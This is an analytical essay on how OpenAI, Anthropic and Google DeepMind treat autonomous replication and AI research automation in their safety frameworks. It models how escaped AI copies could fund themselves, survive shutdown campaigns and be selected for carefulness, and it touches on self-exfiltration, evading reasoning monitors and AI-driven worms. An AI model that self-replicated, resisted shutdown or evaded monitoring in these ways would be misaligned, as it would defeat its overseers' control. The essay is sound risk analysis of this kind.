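OpenAI argued that self-improvement could accelerate AI capabilities in ways that would be hard to track, and that this risk was plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. It wrote that its threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny it gives tracked categories, but that both deserved more research and could qualify in future.

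OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria it thought replication failed, so outsiders have to guess. Measurability is a likely candidate. OpenAI's existing tests mainly showed whether an agent could get a language model working on a server, and estimating the likelihood of thousands of deaths from a score on that task would take a long and rather speculative argument. Severity is another candidate, because a model that copies itself hasn't yet hurt anyone, so the threat model must also cover what the copies do next.

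OpenAI's new definition of replication includes the ability to cause severe harm. To meet it, a model must be able to survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources, and also to commit illegal acts that together amount to severe harm. It must do so without using capabilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere.

A model that does honest freelance work, rents servers with the proceeds and keeps forty copies of itself running for a year would have met OpenAI's 2023 description of a "critical" model. Under the 2025 definition, it would not count unless it could also commit crimes on an enormous scale. If it spread by breaking into other people's computers, OpenAI would treat it as a cybersecurity risk instead. The 2025 definition therefore covers a fairly narrow case, perhaps a model that pays for its growth through fraud and does as much damage as a large natural disaster without any advanced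 hacking.

The consequences of finding that a model can replicate changed even more than the definition did. In 2023, a critical rating could halt development. The 2025 framework lists one potential response to replication, which is to make it a tracked category. OpenAI would have to write the thresholds and choose the safeguards after discovering a model with the ability. It kept the stricter approach for self-improvement. If a model reaches the critical level before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, further development halts.

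Long-range autonomy and replication are both research categories for OpenAI, but long-range autonomy has more practical effect. OpenAI's listed response to it, requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment, already applies to any model with high or critical abilities in a tracked category. A model with some of the abilities needed to replicate itself might therefore get some scrutiny if it was also good at hacking, biology or AI research.

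OpenAI also removed the "low" and "medium" ratings, saying they had played no part in its operational work. The medium level had covered the ability to acquire resources, so the framework no longer included this early stage of replication.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, described the research categories as "future-facing". For each one, OpenAI promised to develop threat models, invest in rigorous tests, and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". It promised to publish test results for each tracked category when it makes a major release, but it set no deadline for the research summaries and did not say how often they should appear. It could therefore find something worrying in a replication test and withhold the result without breaking the terms of its framework, as long as it decided that a summary was not feasible.

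### Where replication stands in late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no threshold or checkpoint for replication and mentions the subject only in its log of past changes. Anthropic must now explain how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess, in risk reports published every three to six months, which gives outside reviewers a chance to ask about replication. A restored threshold would bind Anthropic less than the 2023 one did, because the company now uses thresholds mainly to recommend safeguards for the whole industry and will not promise to follow all of those recommendations if other developers don't.

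Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from 17 April 2026, has no autonomy domain either. Its closest reference to autonomous replication is a remark that Google's security measures also protect against "the risk of the model exfiltrating itself". This covers how a model might get out, but not what it could do afterwards.

Google DeepMind has merged its misalignment section, which took over most of the autonomy risk in 2025, with machine-learning research into a single domain. In that domain, a model that shows enough stealth and awareness of its situation reaches a lower tier, meant for harms that are significant but not severe. The domain's strongest precautions apply only at the two thresholds for severe harm, which a model reaches when it can greatly accelerate AI research or automate it.

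OpenAI's position is less settled. On 18 August 2026, the journalist Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI argued for faster work on monitoring, alignment and containment, citing an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be critically capable at cyberattacks.

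Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* and still referred readers to the April 2025 framework, which lists replication as a research category. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If a model used skills like these to copy itself from one company's servers to another's, this would not count as replication under OpenAI's definition, because hacking is a tracked capability, and the cybersecurity safeguards would have to deal with it.

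OpenAI keeps some of the old replication threshold in a separate document, written to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The document divides loss of control into three tiers. One example for the highest tier is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which is close to what Kinniment and colleagues meant by adaptation. OpenAI sets the bar for severe harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, much lower than in its main framework, and commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But to reach the top tier, a model would also have to outperform the best human experts on most complex projects and evade monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI also calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

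## What counts as automating AI research

When Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI dropped their thresholds for replication, they all kept or added one for research automation. These thresholds use two kinds of definition. A model meets a substitution definition if it could do the work of the company's researchers, and an acceleration definition if AI progress speeds up because AI is doing the research.

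A model can meet one kind without the other. Suppose a model could do everything that a team of thirty researchers does, but the team spends most of its time waiting to use the company's computers. Replacing the team would save thirty salaries but barely change the pace of progress. Another model might be very bad at choosing research questions, yet debug experiments so quickly that the same thirty people finish their next model in half the time.

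The two kinds also give different amounts of warning. OpenAI uses one of each for its highest level, and calls substitution the "leading indicator" and acceleration the "lagging indicator". A company can test whether a model could replace its staff before relying on it, but it can observe faster progress only afterward, when it already has a more capable model.

| Company and date | Substitution | Acceleration |
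| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | All the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No separate test | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | Double the earlier rate of progress, plausibly in large part because of automation |
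| Google, May 2024 | The whole AI research pipeline, at a fraction of the labour cost | For example, algorithmic progress three times as fast |
| Google, since September 2025 | Any Google team working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("Critical") | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

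OpenAI's lower level, "High", measures productivity, so it fits neither column. A model reaches it if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research ...", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. This definition covers how much help researchers get, but does not specify whether the model could replace them or whether progress has sped up.

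### How the wording moved

In October 2024, Anthropic set a single threshold that a model could cross by meeting either kind of definition. Anthropic planned to judge substitution by the model's performance on representative tasks. In March 2025, it split the threshold in two. It required about the same safeguards as before for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher, but at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states, for one that caused dramatic acceleration. Anthropic evidently regarded acceleration as more dangerous than substitution.

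Anthropic dropped the comparison to an entry-level researcher in its February 2026 rewrite. It kept only a "working operationalization", under which a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling AI progress or merely doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress. It also brought back a test of whether models could replace researchers, but with a much higher requirement. The models would now have to be able to replace its "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers".

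Anthropic described the April changes as clarifications that did not significantly alter the policy's substance. That is a fair description of the changes since February, but the threshold for substitution is far higher than it was in 2024. A model could now do the job of every junior researcher in the company and stay below the threshold, as long as the senior staff still had something to contribute. Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier thresholds with lighter safeguards might be sensible, but has not yet added any. Its separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily covers some of the same cases.

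Google DeepMind's first definition, in May 2024, covered a model that "could" significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory "if deployed widely", for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In February 2025, Google changed the measure to overall AI progress and the figure to a doubling, and described the danger as AI progress accelerating "to potentially destabilizing levels". That September, it removed the figure and changed the definition to a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI development, making progress substantially faster than in the past. The April 2026 version keeps this wording.

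Google's acceleration level now depends on what a model has already done, rather than what it could do, which makes it a lagging indicator. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.9 from 2.1, so the number Google dropped was of limited use. But without any figure, Google can decide what "substantially" means after it has seen the result. Google also reserves the right to judge its position from its own record of speeding up research, most of which outsiders can't see. It argues, reasonably, that no outside group is likely to try much harder at this than it does.

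Google's substitution level is also ambiguous. A model that can automate the work of "any team" might be one that can replace at least one team, or one that can replace whichever team you choose. A model could meet the weaker reading by replacing a group that filters training data, but to meet the stronger one it would also have to replace the people who invent new training methods. The stronger reading is more natural, and it fits Google's reason for recommending very high security, which is that such a model could let its owner reach much more powerful capabilities in a short time.

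The companies also differ on how much the automation can cost. In 2024, Google required automation at "a fraction of human labor costs", but by September 2025 it required only roughly comparable costs, so a model that costs about as much as human researchers can now qualify. Anthropic sets a higher limit and counts anything "within a factor of 5". If its research staff cost $400 million a year, models that did the same work for $2 billion would qualify. A high limit is sensible if the price of running a given model tends to fall, because a model that is too expensive to replace anyone now may be cheap enough later the same year.

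### Why doubling the rate squares the yearly factor

Anthropic expressed its 2024 acceleration test in effective compute, which goes up tenfold when a new model performs as well as the old one would have with ten times the training computation. It warned that the concept was fairly new and that how to measure it was an open research question.

Anthropic estimated the normal pace of progress by multiplying three yearly factors. The computation used to train frontier models had grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018. More efficient algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8. Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds, contributed a factor of about 3, though Anthropic called this figure an informal estimate.

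4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

A normal year therefore multiplied effective compute by about 35. Two normal years would multiply it by 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. A model would cross the threshold if the effective compute of the world's best model grew by that factor in a single year, or if Anthropic projected that it would.

Growth in effective compute compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly factor, from 35 to 1,225, rather than doubling it to 70. A year of 70-fold growth would be only about 20% faster than normal, because at the normal rate effective compute grows 70-fold in a little over fourteen months. In general, if a normal year multiplies effective compute by *g*, a year at *r* times the normal rate multiplies it by *g* to the power *r*.

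Anthropic's 2026 policy gives a smaller example. If computation grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined factor is 9, and doubling the rate of progress would mean "something like an 81×" increase. The 9 is an illustration and does not replace the earlier estimate of 35. Under the current policy, the doubling refers to progress in "aggregate capabilities", a looser notion than effective compute.

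Squaring also magnifies errors in the estimate. Improvements after training are the least certain of the three numbers. If they were worth a factor of 2 a year instead of 3, a normal year would come to about 24 and two normal years to about 550, cutting the threshold by more than half.

### The thresholds on one baseline

The companies' numbers are hard to compare directly because Google's tripling in 2024 applied to algorithms, Anthropic's doubling applied to everything, and OpenAI's factor of five applies to the time between model generations. As an illustration, they can all be put on Anthropic's 2024 baseline. Suppose that computing power keeps growing at 4.2 times a year whatever AI does, because it depends on chip factories and power stations. AI researchers can then speed up only the other two factors. Their product, 2.8 × 3 = 8.4, can be called software progress.

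Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so that rates can be compared directly. In base 10:

- computing power: log 4.2 = 0.623
- software: log 8.4 = 0.924
- total: 0.623 + 0.924 = 1.547

To double the overall rate, the total must rise to 2 × 1.547 = 3.094. Computing power still supplies 0.623, so software has to supply the remaining 2.471, which is 2.471 ÷ 0.924 ≈ 2.7 times its normal rate. For a fivefold rate, the total must be 7.735 and software must supply 7.112, about 7.7 times its normal rate.

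| Threshold | Overall rate | Software progress | Yearly growth in effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal year | 1× | 1× | 35× |
| Doubling of overall progress (Anthropic; Google, February 2025) | 2× | 2.7× | About 1,200× |
| Tripling of algorithmic progress (Google, 2024) | 2.2× | 3× | About 2,500× |
| A generation in a fifth of the time (OpenAI, "Critical") | 5× | 7.7× | About 55 million× |

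Google's move from a tripling to a doubling was therefore a smaller change than it looks. If "algorithmic progress" meant all software progress, the threshold fell slightly, from 2.2 to 2 times the overall rate. If it meant only the 2.8 factor, the threshold rose from about 1.6 to 2 times the overall rate.

OpenAI's threshold is much further away than the others. Its example is the step from o1 to o3 taking "just 4 weeks", which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. OpenAI requires the faster pace to last for several months, while the figure of 55 million assumes a whole year. Over three months, effective compute would grow about 86-fold, as much as in fifteen months at the normal rate. In that time, OpenAI would produce about three new generations of model, at four weeks each, before it could be confident that the pace was sustained. The leading indicator is meant to catch the danger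 earlier, but OpenAI's framework does not define "superhuman" for a research scientist.

These comparisons are rough because each company has its own baseline. Anthropic first used the average pace from 2018 to early 2024. It now uses both the pace it would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. OpenAI uses 2024 alone, so if progress that year was unusually quick, its target of a fifth of the 2024 time is even harder to meet than the table suggests. OpenAI also measures the calendar time each model generation takes, and a generation does not represent a fixed amount of effective compute. Google refers only to "historical rates".

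The mix of hardware and software also matters, because the more of normal progress comes from computing power, the more software must speed up to double the overall rate. In Anthropic's 2026 example, each normally contributes a factor of 3 a year. If computing power keeps to its trend, software must contribute a factor of 27 to reach the 81 that doubling requires, which is three times its normal rate (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). A fivefold overall rate would require software to progress at nine times its normal rate.

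### Why twice the productivity is less than twice the progress

Anthropic notes in its 2026 policy that "doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress". One reason is that even if doubling researchers' productivity doubled software progress, computing power would grow no faster. On Anthropic's 2024 baseline, the overall rate of progress would then rise by about 60%.

Software progress probably wouldn't double either, because research includes steps that AI has not sped up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 60 writing code and analysing results and 40 waiting for training runs to finish. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times as fast, those 60 days shrink to 6. The waiting still takes 40 days, so the project takes 46 days in total, which is about 2.2 times as fast as before.

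The general formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

where *p* is the share of the original time that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. In the example, *p* is 0.6 and *s* is 10, which gives 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2. If every project in the field sped up this much and software progress kept pace, the overall rate on Anthropic's 2024 baseline would be about 1.7 times normal, still short of a doubling.

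Better coding alone could not close that gap. If the coding and analysis took no time, the 40 days of waiting would still limit the speed-up to 2.5 times, short of the 2.7 times needed to double overall progress. A fivefold rate of progress requires the software work to go 7.7 times as fast, so the steps that AI doesn't speed up could take no more than about 13% of the original time. A model can therefore be extraordinarily good at most of a researcher's job without reaching any of the acceleration thresholds.

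Limited computing power is the hardest of these bottlenecks to remove. A company with ten times as many AI researchers can have ten times as many ideas, but it can't run ten times as many large experiments on the same number of chips. Human approvals and manual repairs to faulty machines could also hold up a project.

The formula treats the slow steps as fixed, which biases its estimate of the speed-up downward. Researchers who can produce code with almost no effort will reorganise their work around whatever is still scarce. They might test an idea on a model a hundredth of the size, stop bad runs on the first day, or spend far more effort choosing which experiment to run. In the example, cutting the wait from 40 days to 20 would raise the speed-up from 2.2 to 3.8, more than enough for a doubling. AI's ability to reduce the time and compute that experiments need may matter more for these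 thresholds than how much code it writes.

### Hard cases

Suppose that AI writes nearly all of a company's code while progress continues at its old pace. No acceleration definition in force in 2026 would count this as crossing the threshold. The substitution definitions would not either, because researchers also choose problems and interpret results. OpenAI's High level is the exception because its wording can be read either way. Researchers who no longer write their own code have, in a sense, received the assistant that the definition describes, so OpenAI might have to apply its stricter security. It could also argue that without faster progress there has been no "impact".

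The case is harder to judge if progress would have slowed without AI. Suppose effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, but researchers are running out of easy improvements, and growth would have fallen to 3-fold without AI. With AI, it stays at 9-fold. At 3-fold a year, the same growth would take two years, so AI has doubled the rate of progress. Under its April 2026 wording, Anthropic compared progress only with what it would expect without AI's contributions, so a company in this position could well have crossed the threshold in a year when growth was no faster than usual.

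Anthropic decided in July that it should not count. Progress must now also be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, measured over at least three model generations, which in the example means reaching 81. Anthropic reasoned that progress might stay level indefinitely if AI's contribution and the slowdown kept offsetting each other, but it wants the threshold to mark "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". It admitted that this onset had "proven difficult to operationalize".

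The July rule fits that purpose, but a steady rate of progress doesn't necessarily show how much of the work AI is doing, and the slowdown might be temporary. If a chip shortage caused it, progress could jump within months of the shortage ending, with no change in the models. Anthropic's definition covers acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed, so it could act in advance if it saw the jump coming.

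Anthropic explicitly excludes a doubling of progress caused by higher spending. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, extra computing power or a general rise in productivity. Google and OpenAI also exclude spending-driven progress by requiring that the acceleration come from the model. Anthropic's 2024 policy described an ability to "cause" acceleration, but its specific test concerned only how fast effective compute was growing, so a spending boom could have met it.

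Training a model with twice the planned computation raises a year's progress from 35-fold to 70-fold, which is the 20% gain described earlier. For a boom to double the rate of progress through hardware alone, with software improving no faster than before, the computation used for training would have to grow about 148-fold in a year instead of 4.2-fold. A more realistic difficulty arises when a company buys more chips, hires more people and hands more research to AI in the same year, and then has to work out how much each contributed. Anthropic's standard of plausibility is cautious here because it doesn't require the company to prove that automation was responsible.

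Finally, a company might have AI that could replace its researchers but choose not to replace them, perhaps because managers distrust the AI or because paying customers need the chips. The substitution definitions would all count this as crossing the threshold, since they concern what the models can do. Google's 2024 acceleration level would have counted it too, if wide deployment would have sped up research. Google's current level would not, because nobody has used the model to speed up research.

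This case shows why a company that fears acceleration would still want a substitution threshold. If the managers change their minds, progress could go from ordinary to very fast in the time it takes to give the models access to the company's computers. But until it uses the models for research, the company has no record of their work to examine and has to infer from tests on sample tasks whether they could run the whole laboratory.

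## The arguments for ranking research automation above replication

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each explained their new thresholds in a few sentences. AI safety researchers have debated at greater length whether research automation should rank above replication, and their work contains five arguments that it should. Most of these arguments don't depend on the others, so a reader can reject one or two and still accept the ranking.

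### Escaped copies would be weak

The first argument concerns models of roughly human ability. Its supporters accept that an escaped superintelligence, far more capable than any person, would be terrible. Their premises are:

1. An escaped model would have far less computing power than the leading developers.
2. It would have to hide from companies, banks and the police, and the larger its operation grew, the easier it would be to find.
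3. The leading developers would keep improving their models, so the escaped one would fall behind unless it improved itself just as fast.
4. Meanwhile, people would be giving millions of other models, some of them perhaps just as misaligned, legitimate access to important systems, including the ones used for AI research.

One argument for ranking research automation above replication is that a model working inside an AI company or a government is more dangerous than one running on the fringes of the internet.

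The first premise is strongest for the largest models. Suppose a model's weights take up 10 terabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy would need at least sixteen such servers working together. Training a better successor would take far more servers.

People who worry about replication reply that an escaped model can do lasting harm without winning a race, for three reasons. First, nobody can recall open weights. If the police shut down every running copy, the weights would still be on thousands of hard drives, and anyone with a copy could run the model again. Second, an agent that earns more than its computing costs can pay for more copies of itself. Third, selection favours the copies that are best at surviving, whatever their developer intended.

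Some invented numbers show how the second and third claims work. Suppose a copy's server rents for $3 an hour, and starting another copy costs $1,080, which is fifteen days' rent in advance. A copy that earns $4.50 an hour has $1.50 left after rent, or $1,080 over a thirty-day month. That is enough to pay for one new copy, so the population doubles every month.

Now suppose that defenders find and close a fixed share of the copies at the start of each month, and the survivors carry on earning. If a month's earnings multiply the survivors by *g*, and defenders shut down a share *s*, the population changes each month by a factor of

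*g* × (1 − *s*)

Growth stops when this factor equals 1, which happens when *s* = 1 − 1/*g*. A population that would otherwise double every month stops growing if defenders shut down half of it every month. The table starts from 100 copies.

| Earnings per hour | Monthly growth without shutdowns | Copies after a year, no shutdowns | Copies after a year, 25% shut down monthly | Copies after a year, 50% shut down monthly | Monthly shutdowns needed to stop growth |
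| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3.75 | 1.5× | 13,000 | 410 | 3 | 33% |
| $4.50 | 2× | 410,000 | 13,000 | 100 | 50% |
| $6.00 | 3× | 53 million | 1.7 million | 13,000 | 67% |

The largest totals are unrealistic because they assume that paid work never runs out. The copies would compete with one another, and their earnings would fall. If defenders shut down 25% of the copies each month, the population would level off, but not disappear, once earnings fell to $3.50 an hour. At that level each surviving copy saves $360 a month, a third of the price of a new copy, so 75 survivors can replace the 25 that defenders shut down.

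Epiphanie Gedeon, who helped make the case in 2024 for worrying about replication, thinks the main disagreement is over whether an escaped agent would then stagnate or keep growing in ability and ambition. Gedeon was very unsure which, and thought that identity checks at every provider of computing power would slow an agent's first steps considerably. Some evidence for this comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that models were good at renting suitable computers and handling cryptocurrency but failed its simulated identity check completely.

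Selection for careful copies makes the defenders' job harder than it appears in the table. Suppose that 90 of the 100 copies are careless and 10 are careful, and that both kinds would double every month if left alone. Each month defenders catch 60% of the careless copies but only 20% of the careful ones. The total falls to 88 after one month and 83 after two, which looks like success, but the careful copies are growing by 60% a month. By the fourth month the total is back above 100, and after a year there are about 2,800 copies, nearly all of them careful.

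Selection only works if copies differ and pass on their differences, so an agent would have to change its weights, instructions or tools as it spread. Sceptics add that blind selection is much slower than deliberate engineering by a well-funded laboratory. That is a good reason to doubt that escaped copies would overtake the laboratories, but they only need to evade the people hunting them to survive.

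The costs also change if the agent steals its computing power, because it then pays no rent. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, studied worms driven by AI agents, which, unlike older worms, don't depend on one predetermined flaw. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a forum post about that research, argues that small open-weight models could do a great deal of damage this way, even though they are far less capable than the leading models. Sceptics expect defenders to use the leading models to secure the most valuable computers, leaving the worms with neglected machines. They may be right about data centres, but hospitals and town councils are often slow to fix even well-known flaws, which an attacker can exploit without a frontier model.

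The third premise also depends on the leading developers continuing to advance. If governments agreed to slow AI development, escaped copies could catch up, and fear of this might make a slowdown harder to agree on. Sceptics answer that governments coordinated enough to restrain the largest AI companies could also cut off most of the computing power available to rogue agents. But a few hundred separate groups of agents, each running on its own hardware, would be harder to find than companies with known addresses and executives.

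The argument is a good reason to rank replication below research automation as a route to AI takeover, but a weaker reason to stop treating replication as a danger. A population of agents funded by fraud could be far behind the frontier and still be very hard to get rid of.

### Replication was only a proxy

Some sceptics also think replication became prominent through a misunderstanding. Testers chose it as a benchmark because it was concrete and roughly tracked other dangers that were harder to measure. Other people then began to treat it as a threat in its own right.

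The sceptics think the ability to replicate was a poor guide to those other dangers because a model probably needs no more skill than a decent software engineer to rent servers and run copies of itself on them. The attacks that worry people most might need expert or even superhuman hacking. A model could therefore pass a replication test long before it was very dangerous, and its developer would have to adopt strong safeguards too early.

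The history partly supports this account. ARC Evals presented a model's failure on a replication test as a simple argument for its safety, and Anthropic later described its own replication threshold as a stopgap. But METR also imagined terrorists releasing self-spreading agents, and Google DeepMind reasoned that a model able to pay for its own growth would remove a natural limit on how much harm someone could do. The people who took replication seriously therefore had threat models in mind, persuasive or not, and had not simply misread a benchmark.

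A test with a low bar is also useful when models fail it, because one inexpensive test then rules out many of the ways a model could do harm on its own in the outside world.

The sceptics have two replies to this. First, the test is uninformative about a model inside an AI company, because that model doesn't need to rent a server when its developer has already given it thousands. Second, an easy test stops being informative once models pass it, because the developer then learns only that it needs another test.

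The second reply is correct, but it doesn't settle what the next test should be. A developer could write a harder replication test, for instance one in which defenders try to shut the copies down. The three companies turned to research automation instead. It is a flawed proxy for danger in general, because automating a laboratory's research is so difficult that a model could become dangerous in other ways well before it crossed that threshold. Replication tests have the opposite fault, since they can flag a model that is still fairly harmless.

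### Research automation would bring the other dangers with it

The case for research automation as a threat in its own right has three premises:

1. AI that can do AI research will make AI progress much faster.
2. Faster progress will bring other dangerous capabilities sooner and closer together.
3. Oversight and defences will not speed up by as much.

If all three are true, research automation multiplies other risks, including replication. A developer that waited for each danger to appear before preparing for it could face several within the same few months.

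Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make this case in the most detail in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. On the third premise, they argue that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. They expect a smaller gap between attack and defence in cybersecurity, where both are mostly digital.

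They also expect oversight to weaken, because as people do less of the research, they get fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. Rapid progress could undermine checks on power. A state with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this.

#### Whether software progress can feed on itself

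The first premise is the most disputed. A company can use better software in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to manufacture and install. The important question is therefore whether software progress alone could keep accelerating, as better AI does more research and produces still better AI. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's existing computers could support a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers.

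A large workforce is not enough if discoveries keep getting harder to make. Economists compare the two effects using the returns to research effort, or *r*. When progress is steady, *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it.

Suppose that effort grows by 10% a year and efficiency by 12%, so *r* is 1.2. If AI does all the research, a 12% gain in efficiency lets the same chips do 12% more research. Effort then grows by 12% instead of 10%, which raises efficiency by about 14%, and then by about 17%. If *r* were 0.8, growth would instead fall from 10% to 8% to 6.4%. The real process doesn't move in such neat steps, but fully automated research still accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

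Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, which fall between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and there were no other constraints, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. The data behind these estimates are limited, and Chan and colleagues call the uncertainty substantial.

A shortage of computing power is the most likely obstacle, because a larger AI workforce doesn't bring more chips for experiments. Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is high, a company can make up for scarce chips by choosing its experiments more carefully. If it is close to zero, extra researchers add almost nothing without extra chips.

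*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) contains the first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers at leading AI companies, and its two models give opposite results. In the baseline model, chips and researchers are strong substitutes, so software progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. The alternative model accounts for useful experiments getting larger as the leading AI models do, and its estimate is about zero, which would prevent an intelligence explosion.

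The disagreement is partly about how well small experiments predict results for large models. Researchers can already predict some of these results from very small models, and AI might get better at this. But some ideas work at small scale and fail at large scale. Outsiders can't tell which view is closer to the truth until companies publish more about how they use their chips.

The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) doesn't address this problem because it leaves out the chips needed for experiments. The paper does usefully separate two ways better AI could speed up research, by getting more work out of each chip and by shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), on the step from human-level to superhuman AI, raises a different concern, that self-improvement could fizzle out because good feedback and evaluation can't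 grow fast enough to keep up.

These studies mostly concern what would happen once AI did nearly all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do part of the work. It multiplies three quantities: the returns to research, the amount that better AI adds to research effort, and the amount that better algorithms add to AI's capabilities. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without more people or chips.

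They measure capability on an index that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. By their estimate, the loop becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised productivity by about 9%, though that figure has been rising lately.

So the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. Even so, in the same model, if the three quantities stayed constant, a loop of that strength would make the progress that comes from hiring more researchers about two and a half times as fast as it would be with no loop (1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5). Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation back-of-the-envelope, and it relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Chan and colleagues also say that productivity gains are approaching the threshold, but they cite an earlier version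 of the same work, so their claim is not independent evidence.

#### Whether the other dangers would follow

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not bring every other dangerous capability with it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. An AI system can test a faster training method in minutes, but finding out whether a new pathogen spreads between people or whether a fraud will fool a bank takes longer. AI could therefore improve quickly at programming and mathematics while its other abilities improved at closer to their old pace.

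Narrow progress could also come in spurts. If software already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, AI can at most double the software's speed. A developer might then see a few months of dramatic gains followed by a return to the normal pace.

This objection is weaker for replication than for biological weapons, because replication depends heavily on programming and operating computers, the abilities most likely to improve in a narrow acceleration. But the parts of replication that depend on deceiving people and institutions might lag behind.

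A more basic objection is that replication can be dangerous whether or not research automation leads to it, so it needs its own test. If running copies of itself takes only the skills of a competent engineer, a model could acquire that ability years before any model could automate a laboratory, and a threshold for research automation would give no warning of this.

Supporters of the ranking can reply with the first argument, that a weak model's copies would be weak too. But the two arguments are in tension. If research needs enormous numbers of chips, escaped copies can't improve much, but runaway improvement inside the laboratories is also less likely. If clever software can replace chips, runaway improvement is more likely, but an escaped model that is good at research could also make progress on modest hardware.

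*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes this second case, in which agents copy their own software onto the internet, acquire resources, and become extremely dangerous only after months or years of improving themselves. The leading laboratories would probably still be ahead of them, with the same methods and many more chips. Their lead would be little comfort if the escaped agents had become capable of killing large numbers of people. Anyone who believes that software can improve quickly on a fixed stock of chips therefore has more reason to worry about replication by models that are good at research.

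### Research automation is easier to measure

A threshold is useful only if a developer can tell when a model has crossed it. AI research happens on computers, much of it produces a clear score, and companies have unmatched data on their own researchers' work. A company can compare a model with a human expert on the same research problem, but it can't responsibly release a model onto the internet to see whether it survives for a year. Supporters of the ranking conclude that developers should set thresholds for research automation now and wait to set them for replication until they understand it better, which is roughly the reason OpenAI gave.

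An immature threat model justifies delaying a threshold but not testing less, and it can be a reason to spend more on testing. Suppose a company has studied one risk thoroughly and puts the chance of a disaster at 2%. It has barely studied another and can say only that the chance is between 0.1% and 10%. Another test of the first risk will probably change the estimate very little. A good test of the second could show that the company can ignore that risk, or that it should put it ahead of everything else.

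A threshold that nobody can measure reliably might force a company to delay a harmless model, or let managers pick whichever test gives the answer they want. These problems are no reason to stop measuring, because a company can run tests and publish the results without attaching a threshold to them.

Replication is also easier to measure than the argument suggests. Black, Stickland and colleagues, in work that AISI published, built RepliBench, a set of tests that divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing copies on other computers, and keeping them running for long periods. A developer could set a threshold for each part, or for whichever part the model does worst. This wouldn't show whether a model could do all four in sequence while people tried to stop it, but tests of research automation have a similar gap, since nobody tests a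 model by having it run a whole laboratory.

The other half of the comparison is doubtful too. Companies can measure how well a model does on research tasks much more easily than they can establish how fast AI is progressing and how much of that progress is due to AI. Cunningham and colleagues list two published estimates of how quickly algorithms improve across the whole process of building a model, 3.5-fold a year and tenfold a year. Because this growth compounds, the higher estimate implies progress about 1.8 times as fast as the lower one (log 10 ÷ log 3.5 ≈ 1.8).

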